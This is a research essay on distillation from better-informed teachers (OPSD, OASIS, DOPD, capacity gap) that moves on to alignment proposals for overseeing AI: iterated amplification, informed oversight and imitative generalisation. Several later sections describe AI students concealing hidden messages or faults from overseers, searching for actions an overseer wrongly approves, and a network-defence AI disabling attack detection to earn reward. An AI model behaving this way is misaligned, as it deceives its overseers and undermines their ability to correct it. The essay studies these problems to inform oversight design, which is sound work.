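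Hossain and colleagues compare a teacher that sees the full solution with the student working alone, and conclude that the teacher's advantage on failed attempts shrinks from 40 points to 17 as the model grows. But the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 9 points lower on the teacher's prompt with the solution left blank than on the student's own prompt. Compared with that blank version, the solution added 40 points for the smaller model and 26 for the larger one, so the advantage still shrinks, but by less.

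More information didn't fix every failure. Even with the answer in its prompt, the smaller model failed in 23% of continuations and the larger one in 33%, possibly because earlier wrong steps misled them. Each problem contains enough information to determine its answer, so the 40 points that the solution added for the smaller model mostly measure what the model failed to work out.

In the recovery test, an unrelated solution was useless or harmful, yet in training it often worked as well as the right one. These results are compatible because the model can use the solution during the recovery test, but after training it keeps only the habits it learned from the teacher. An unrelated solution can encourage useful habits even if it doesn't help solve the problem at hand.

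### OASIS: training on attempts that succeeded

In these experiments, about 70% of the attempts that OPSD trained on never reached a correct answer. At 1.7 billion parameters, 62% of all attempts hit the length limit before giving any answer. These failed attempts are also where the teacher depends most on the hidden solution. Hossain and colleagues designed OASIS to train on successful attempts instead:

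1. The student writes eight answers to each problem.
2. A program checks the final answers and normally skips problems with no correct one.
3. The program selects the shortest correct answer as the text to train on.
4. The teacher sees another of the student's attempts at the same problem, usually a failed one, in place of the reference solution.
5. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities along the selected text, with the same loss as in OPSD.

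On successful attempts, the contents of the teacher's prompt have little effect on its predictions. Replacing the reference solution with one of the student's failed attempts shifted only about 6.5% of the teacher's probability between tokens. OASIS therefore uses most of the hidden information to choose the text instead of putting it in the teacher's prompt. The student wrote the selected text without help, so the text doesn't depend on facts the student lacks.

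| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 59.9% | 62.6% |
| GRPO | 37.7% | 60.5% | 62.9% |
| OPSD | 40.2% | 61.8% | 62.8% |
| OASIS | 40.7% | 63.7% | 65.8% |

The gain from OPSD falls from 3.05 points in the smallest model to 0.14 in the largest, while the gain from OASIS stays between 3.2 and 3.8. The difference between the two methods in the smallest model could be due to chance. The larger models had one training run each.

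OASIS needs no written solutions, but the student has to write far more text than with OPSD. At 1.7 billion parameters, the student wrote 43.5 million tokens in 100 steps with OASIS, compared with 2.8 million with OPSD.

OASIS may work for reasons other than avoiding missing information. A correct attempt shows how to finish an answer, unlike a cut-off one, and choosing the shortest correct attempt may discourage rambling. GRPO used the same answer checks and gained at most 0.6 points, so checking alone doesn't explain the result.

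### Giving teacher and student the same hint

*DOPD* applies the comparison described earlier to every token. Its teacher is a larger model, and the privileged information is a hint that breaks the problem into steps without giving the answer. The program gives the hint to both teacher and student and compares the probabilities they assign to the token the student wrote.

Suppose the teacher with the hint gives a token a probability of 90% and the student without it gives 20%, a difference of 1.50 in log probability. If the student gives the token 85% once it has the hint, 1.45 of the difference comes from the hint and only 0.06 remains. If the student reaches only 30% with the hint, 1.10 remains, which points to a lack of ability. The part due to the hint includes both facts the student couldn't know and steps it failed to work out.

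The researchers tested whether tokens with a large remaining difference are more useful for training. They trained students by ordinary on-policy distillation but left 20% of the tokens out of the loss. Leaving out the tokens with the largest difference roughly halved the student's gain after 100 steps, while leaving out those with the smallest difference, or a random 20%, had almost no effect. The tokens with the largest difference mattered even more in models that also process images.

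*DOPD* uses this result to choose what the student should copy:

- **Large difference, teacher more confident:** the student copies the teacher's full probabilities, with full weight.
- **Large difference, student more confident:** the student is pulled lightly towards its own predictions with the hint.
- **Small difference, both confident:** the student copies the teacher lightly.
- **Small difference, neither confident:** the student is pulled very lightly towards its own predictions with the hint.

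With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, this raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on eight benchmarks from 39.1% to 51.4%. Ordinary distillation raised it to 43.9%, and the teacher scored 52.8% without hints. But the hints came from GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, so some of the improvement over ordinary distillation may come from the hints themselves.

Hints didn't always help. Giving them only to the teacher or only to the student helped at first but later hurt performance. Giving them to both while treating all tokens the same produced smaller gains than using no hints.

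### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

If teacher and student see the same input, no information is missing, and any shortfall comes from ability or training. *DOPD* includes such a test. A 0.6-billion-parameter student that scored 26.2% before training learned from teachers of three sizes:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, DOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
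| 1.7 billion parameters | 39.1% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| 4 billion | 51.6% | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| 8 billion | 52.8% | 29.7% | 40.3% |

With ordinary distillation, the strongest teacher produced the weakest student, a pattern researchers call the capacity gap. The differences are small and are reported without error margins, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student did equally well with the two larger teachers. DOPD reversed this order, but only DOPD used hints.

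Limited capacity alone can't explain why a better teacher would make a small student worse. If a teacher's probabilities were exactly right, the student that matched them most closely, measured by KL divergence, would also be the best possible student by that measure. The reversal must therefore involve errors in the teacher, training that stops short of the closest match, or a mismatch between the training loss and the test metric. In on-policy training, a large teacher also has to score text from a small student that the teacher would rarely produce, and its feedback on such text may be poor.

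The capacity gap also appears when models learn to predict ordinary text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula that predicts a student's cross-entropy from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's cross-entropy. The teacher's size matters only because it affects how well the teacher predicts text. Improving the teacher helps the student up to a point, after which further improvement makes the student worse. They attribute this to a difference in capacity to learn rather than in size itself.

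Their formula also shows that distillation from an existing teacher beats ordinary training up to an amount of computation that grows with the student's size. But if a company would have to train a teacher for just one student, it usually does better to train the student directly.

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that models with up to about 3 billion parameters didn't consistently benefit from copying long chains of reasoning or the work of larger models. They often did better with shorter, simpler reasoning, and a mixture of long and short examples worked better than either kind alone. According to Li and colleagues' summary, more recent research on distillation with on-policy methods also found that the teacher must be stronger than the student and reason in a compatible way.

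### Does self-distillation help larger students less?

Hossain and colleagues suggest that OPSD's gain shrinks as models get larger because a stronger student learns less from the solution. Other experiments don't show this steady decline. The table shows the change in average accuracy on maths competitions, in percentage points, when the teacher sees the full solution.

| Study | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
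|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, 100 steps | +3.05 | +1.98 | +0.14 |
| Tian and colleagues, best results within 200 steps | +7.96 | +3.15 | +4.54 |
| Li and colleagues, 50 steps, both thinking | +4.0 | −2.2 | −3.3 |

The smallest model gained the most in all three competitions, but the largest still gained 4.5 points in one of them. Tian and colleagues chose the best of eight stopping points separately for each competition, which inflates their figures. The amount of training also matters. Hossain and colleagues list another OPSD run with twice as many problems per step and up to 200 steps. In that run, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 64.8%, about 2 points above its starting score.

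Larger models also start with higher scores, and the problems they still get wrong are presumably harder. A smaller gain therefore doesn't show that a model had less to learn from the solution.

A student's earlier training can matter more than its size. Li and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on worked maths solutions, which raised its accuracy from 7% to 35%. OPSD then cut its accuracy to 2%, and the model rarely gave answers in the required format. The finished Qwen3 model of the same size lost only about 4 points under OPSD.

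### Agreement with the teacher

Nearly all the results above measure accuracy or how well a model predicts text, not how often the student makes the same decisions as the teacher. Two studies measured how often the teacher and student had the same most likely next token.

Li and colleagues did this before training, on text that the students had written, and averaged the results over ten models.

| What the teacher sees | Agreement with the student |
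|---|---|
| Final answer only | 98.0% |
| Another problem's solution | 95.0% |
| Full solution | 93.3% |
| Full solution and a long record of the reasoning | 90.6% |

The teacher given only the final answer was the closest to the student, but it produced the worst students in the five-model comparison, so a teacher that starts out close to the student isn't necessarily better to copy.

Hossain and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with its teacher during training. With OPSD, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's agreement fell from 93.2% of tokens to 88.8%, even though it was trained to match the teacher. The cap on each token's loss, described earlier, may partly explain the drop. The student's accuracy rose by 3 points over the same training. With OASIS, agreement stayed at about 93% for this model but ended at 85% for the 4-billion-parameter one.

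At 93% agreement, the teacher and student differ on about 60 tokens in an 860-token answer. Many of these differences may be harmless variations in wording, but a single one can change the final answer.

When each problem has only one correct answer, a difference in accuracy limits how often two models can reach the same final answer. In the recovery test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was right in 37% of continuations without the solution and 77% with it. Its answers with and without the solution therefore differed in at least 40% of cases, even if it was right with the solution every time it was right without it.

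## Arguments from AI alignment about imitating an overseer

In some proposals for keeping advanced AI under human control, designers train a model on the decisions of an overseer they have deliberately made stronger than the model. If the model copies those decisions badly, it may lack the skill or good judgement that made the overseer worth copying.

Iterated amplification, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed, works like this:

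1. Train a first model to answer questions as a person would.
2. Give the person several copies of that model as assistants. The person splits a hard question into parts, passes them to the copies and combines their answers.
3. Train a new model to give the group's answer directly.
4. Give the person copies of the new model, and repeat.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* explains the scheme using the example of a personal assistant. The first model can't do anything new, but it runs much faster than the person and in many copies, so the person can do more with the copies than alone. The overseer may also have more time and better tools.

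The student is therefore weaker than its overseer in every round. Suppose the person consults five copies for each question. The first model copies one person's work, and the next three copy the equivalent of 6, 31 and 156 people's work. If each of the 156 people's contributions has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and any error makes the final answer wrong, the fourth model is right only 21% of the time. An overseer that checks its assistants' answers would do better, but small copying errors still matter more here than in a task where the student copies its teacher once.

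This overseer mostly adds computation. The assistants' answers usually follow from the question, so a strong enough student could work them out. If the overseer also looks things up with a tool that the student won't have, the student lacks information as well.

### The case against mimicry

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers an AI that predicts what its user would do and does it. The appeal is safety, since the AI "never does anything you wouldn't do" and so wouldn't plot to take over the world unless its user would.

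The user may see things the AI can't. Christiano doesn't think this is a serious problem, because the AI can predict the user's behaviour from whatever its own sensors show. Predicting this way is the policy averaging described earlier, and it does more harm than he suggests. The code-review student approves faulty changes, which an overseer with the test results never does. Each of the student's decisions is one the overseer makes in some case that looks the same to the student, but not necessarily in the current case. So missing information is enough to break the safety promise.

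Christiano's own objection is that the imitator may be less capable than the person it imitates. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

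The table compares three robots. The last column uses a different kind of measure, explained below.

| What the robot does | Successful stacks | Same behaviour as the person | KL divergence, robot first | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always knocks the blocks over | 0% | 5% | 4.3 bits | 9.5 |
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 0% | Infinite | 1.45 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise knocks them over | 95% | 0.25% | Infinite | 0.95 |

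If the person's probabilities come first in the KL divergence, it is infinite for all three, because none of them ever stacks the blocks quickly. But if the robot had a small, fixed chance of stacking them quickly, this loss would also be lowest when the robot put all the remaining probability on knocking the blocks over.

The robot should stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Poisoned Doors had the same structure, except that the student lacked information rather than ability. A language model can have this problem too. A teacher that multiplies large numbers in one step never shows the written working that a weaker student needs to get the right answer.

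One reply is to use a measure that treats slow stacking as closer to fast stacking than to failure. The last column does this with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount of change needed to turn one distribution of behaviour into the other. Here, changing a stack's speed counts as 1 and changing success into failure counts as 10. The best robot under this measure stacks slowly 95% of the time, though it still copies the person's failures. However, someone has to choose these values, and there is no obvious way to do so for written answers. For example, two proofs can differ by one symbol when only one of them is right.

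A predictor good enough to learn everything the person does wouldn't fail like this. But iterated amplification strengthens the overseer in every round, so a model of fixed size eventually can't keep up. Christiano wrote the essay mainly with that case in mind.

### Why an exact copy can be harder than equal skill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of iterated amplification, argues in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that exact imitation generally takes more than superior skill. Very few of the many ways to match someone's skill at a task would be indistinguishable from how that person does it. For example, it's easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper.

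To agree with an overseer every time, a student has to reproduce the overseer's mistakes. Suppose the overseer makes the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time. A student that is always right agrees with it in only 90% of cases, and a student that is also right 90% of the time but makes its mistakes independently agrees in 82%.

An imitator may use much of its capacity to learn quirks of the overseer that have nothing to do with the task, while a model that learns from reward can ignore them. But an imitator only has to predict what the overseer would do in situations that actually come up, whereas a model that plans also has to predict what would happen if it acted differently.

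Imitation is harder when more of the overseer's output has to match. Copying the decision to approve or block a code change is much easier than copying every word of the overseer's review. Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing when the imitation has to be close enough to pass for the original, and it doesn't show that a student can't match a short list of decisions.

### Learning from the overseer's evaluations

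If the overseer scores the student's actions instead of demonstrating the task, the robot can stack its blocks slowly and still get a good score. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls it sensible to fall back on maximising this score, and says this was the only response researchers understood well at the time, although he hoped to avoid some of its problems.

Unlike imitation, evaluation also lets the student benefit from the overseer's extra information without having to reproduce the overseer's decisions. When approving a faulty change does ten times as much harm as blocking a sound one, the code-review student should block changes even after a good clue. The overseer can score the harm more accurately by using the test results, and the student learns from those scores to block changes, even though it never sees the tests.

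This works only if the scores reflect consequences. If the overseer instead gives one point whenever the student makes the decision the overseer would have made, the student does best by following the clue, and it again agrees with the overseer at most 80% of the time.

Evaluation can also be expensive. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the student, scoring every action makes training many times more expensive, so the student has to learn from scores on a small share of its actions.

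### The informed oversight problem

The wiki page *Informed oversight* describes how even an overseer that is smarter than the student may not know what the student knew when it acted. The overseer wants the student to choose an action y with a high value U(y), but the student learns from the overseer's score B(y). For the training to work as intended, B(y) has to be as good an estimate of U(y) as the student could make. This is hard to guarantee because the student may have had thoughts while choosing y that never occurred to the overseer.

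The page gives four examples. Two of them use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

| What the overseer wants | What the student knows | What the student could show |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a Sudoku grid that fits a full solution | The full solution it started from | The full solution |
| An output of the one-way function for some input that starts with 111 | The input it used | The input |
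| A cat picture with no hidden message | Whether it hid one | The message, if there is one |
| A string that is *not* such an output for any short input | How it made the string | The input, if there is one |

A comment on the page distinguishes the first two cases from the last two. In the first two, the student can prove that its action is good, so the overseer can ask for the proof. In the last two, there is no short proof that the action is good, only a proof that it is bad, and a student trained to get a high score has no incentive to provide it.

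In the code-review example, the student might write the changes as well as judge them. An overseer with hidden tests can catch many faults, but the student may have privileged information of its own about a case that the tests don't cover.

The overseer could examine the student's reasoning as well as its actions. This would solve the problem in principle, but it requires the overseer to understand how the student works internally, which may not be possible.

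Christiano suggested having the student explain each action and rewarding it for the overseer's evaluation plus how informative the explanation is. William Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation can lower the evaluation. If admitting a fault adds 1 point for informativeness but takes 5 points off the evaluation, the student does better not to admit it. A large enough bonus for informativeness would fix that, but according to the comment on the wiki page, a student that chooses both the action and the explanation can earn the bonus by choosing actions that give it a lot to explain.

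In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes making up for rare detection with a large penalty. If the overseer catches a hidden message once in 1,000 times, and hiding it gains the student 1 point, any penalty above 1,000 points makes hiding lose the student points on average. The overseer needs a set of possible advice that always includes at least one piece that would expose the concealment. The student also has to understand the rule. A student that learns only from experience has a 37% chance of hiding 1,000 messages without being penalised, and until the first penalty it has only learned that hiding earns points.

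Saunders also outlines an experiment, without results, in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*. A student alters data to conceal a sensitive fact while changing as little else as possible. The overseer sees the true labels for half of each batch and tries to predict the rest.

### Students that exploit the evaluation

A student that learns from scores will look for any action that scores well, including actions that the overseer wrongly approves. Suppose a company uses an AI to protect its network and rewards it whenever there is no sign of an attack. The AI can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by disabling the system that detects them.

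An overseer's mistakes can be a bigger problem than its error rate suggests. Suppose it wrongly approves one bad action in 1,000. It will almost always catch a single bad action that a student proposes by accident, but a student that searches through 1,000 bad actions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the overseer approves. Training can carry out this search even if the student doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because it reinforces whatever the overseer approves.

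The simplest defence is to give a low score to any action the overseer doesn't understand. But some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a student that may never use them will lose to a less cautious competitor. There is also no clear boundary between actions the overseer understands and actions it doesn't, because almost any action has some consequences that nobody foresaw.

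The overseer could instead approve any plan that it would have approved if the plan had been its own. It would then make the same mistakes as when it acts alone. However, an overseer usually understands why its own plans should work, while the student's plans may come from a search for approval, which favors plans that the overseer approves by mistake.

Letting the overseer study the student's training data would narrow the gap, since much of what the student knows comes from that data, but the overseer might not learn the same things from it. The overseer can lack either information or the computation needed to use it, just as the student can.

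Another option is to start from imitation and use a KL penalty to keep the student from moving too far from it. This limits how far the student can exploit the scores, but it can also block the improvement that evaluation is meant to bring. If the imitating robot never stacks slowly, a strict penalty keeps it from learning to do so.

The best argument for imitation is that a perfectly trained copy of a group of people would behave like that group, and researchers can ask whether such a group is trustworthy. It's much harder to say what a perfect maximiser of approval would do. But this argument applies to perfect copies, and a student in iterated amplification is always an imperfect copy. The group may also need to search for highly rated answers to solve hard problems, which would reintroduce the risks of evaluation.

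### Meeting halfway

Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes a way to keep imitation without asking for the impossible. The overseer does the task in a way that the student can copy. Three players take part:

- **The overseer** always completes the task and, within that limit, tries to make its work look like the student's.
- **The student** tries to make its work look like the overseer's.
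- **An evaluator**, which is another AI system, tries to tell them apart. It gains a point when it guesses correctly, and the student loses one.

In the blocks example, the overseer would slow down to 10 seconds, and the student could then match it. If the student knocked the blocks over, the evaluator would know it was the student, because the overseer never fails.

Messikommer and colleagues provide some evidence for the general idea with experiments in which robot teachers learned to be easier to copy. But those teachers were trained networks that could adapt over many attempts in a simulator. A human overseer has to understand what distinguishes their behaviour from the student's, so the evaluator must explain its guesses or give detailed feedback. Christiano acknowledges that the procedure takes a lot of labour and that the overseer may need AI assistants to work out how to imitate the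 student.

The student can learn only what he calls the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, which may be much less than either can do alone. If the overseer can move only by walking and the student only by crawling, the intersection includes no way of moving. The scheme can still do better than imitation, as the blocks example shows, but only where the overseer can do the task in the student's way.

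Hidden information limits imitation in the same way. In the code-review task, the student sees a clue but not the test results. If the task is to approve exactly the changes that pass, the student can't do it, and the overseer would also fail if it made its decisions look like the student's. If the task is only to do as little harm as the clue allows, the student can copy an overseer that ignores the test results, but not the original overseer, which uses them.

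Christiano considers the scheme safer than maximising approval because only the overseer tries to bring about results in the outside world. But the student still learns to fool an evaluator, so it could learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. He answers that a clever enough evaluator would treat a catastrophic action as a sign that it came from the student.

### Imitative generalisation

The remaining proposal is to give the overseer the student's knowledge. Beth Barnes describes it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI. She is concerned with models that have more information than people do. People can train such a model only on questions whose answers they can provide or at least check, and it may learn to answer as a person would even when it has the information to answer more accurately.

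Her example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky is standing on snow. The people doing the labelling don't know the breeds. A model trained directly on the photos might learn that a white background means "husky" and then fail on a husky standing on grass. Imitative generalisation looks for written instructions, z, that people can use:

1. People judge how plausible different instructions are, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
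2. People judge how likely each label is for a given photo if the instructions are correct, and a model learns to predict that too.
3. A program searches for the instructions with the highest value of log prior(z) + Σ log P(label | photo, z), where the sum runs over the labelled photos.
4. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photos, and a final model learns to copy them.

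People find "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a more sensible definition than "lots of white at the bottom of the picture", so the first should be chosen if both fit the photos equally well. The final model then copies people who know the chosen definition, which the model may not have been given. But the definition is the same for every photo, so the model can learn it during training and isn't missing any information.

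In this scheme, human judgement protects against bad rules only if someone can write good rules precisely enough to fit the labels well. Suppose people consider the wolf-like definition 100 times as plausible as the snow rule, but it is a little vague, so it gives each correct label a probability of 95%, while the snow rule gives 99%. After 100 photos, the better fit favours the snow rule by a factor of about 62, so the wolf-like definition still scores higher overall. After 200 photos, the factor is about 3,800, and the snow rule scores higher.

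Barnes recognises that this may be impossible for some kinds of knowledge. A description of everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long, and it's even less clear how to explain protein folding to a person in words. Searching through long texts is also slow, because there is no gradient to show which change would help. She suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what each part does. A person could then use the network's "floppy ears" detector without knowing how it works. But the notes have to be true. A snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the original photos, so someone would have to notice that it ignores ears, tail and coat. Barnes calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

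### Testing the arguments on distilled graders

An example like the blocks can prove without an experiment that a training objective sometimes rewards the wrong behaviour, because one valid case is enough. But it can't show how often real models face such cases or how much they lose. Whether a student will find an overseer's blind spots depends on how many there are and how hard training searches for them, both of which have to be measured.

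Automatic graders would be a good test of whether a weaker model can learn a better-informed overseer's decisions. A company could have a strong model grade answers with a reference answer or marking guide in its prompt, then train a cheaper model to give the same grades without seeing either. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Barnes and Saunders offer arguments and proposals but don't report how often such a grader agrees with the strong model, though other researchers may have measured this.

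The earlier results suggest that the student can learn the marking guide from the grades if the same guide applies to every answer, much as the students of Lopez-Paz and colleagues learned which three inputs mattered when the same three mattered every time. If each question has its own hidden guide, the student would have to work out what that guide probably rewards. It could in principle do this for a maths problem with one correct answer by solving the problem, but it can't for an essay question whose guide reflects one examiner's taste.

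A useful experiment would measure how often the student agrees with the overseer on new questions and report the rate separately for good and bad answers. If 90% of answers are good, a student that accepts everything agrees with the overseer 90% of the time. The researchers would also need to know how consistent the overseer is, because random variation in its grades limits how often any student can agree with it.

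Giving the student grader the reference answer too would show how much it disagrees with the overseer when both have the same information. Finally, the researchers could train another model to write answers that the student grader scores highly, then compare the two graders again on those answers. A grader can agree with its overseer on nearly all ordinary answers and still be easily fooled by a model trained to get high scores from it.
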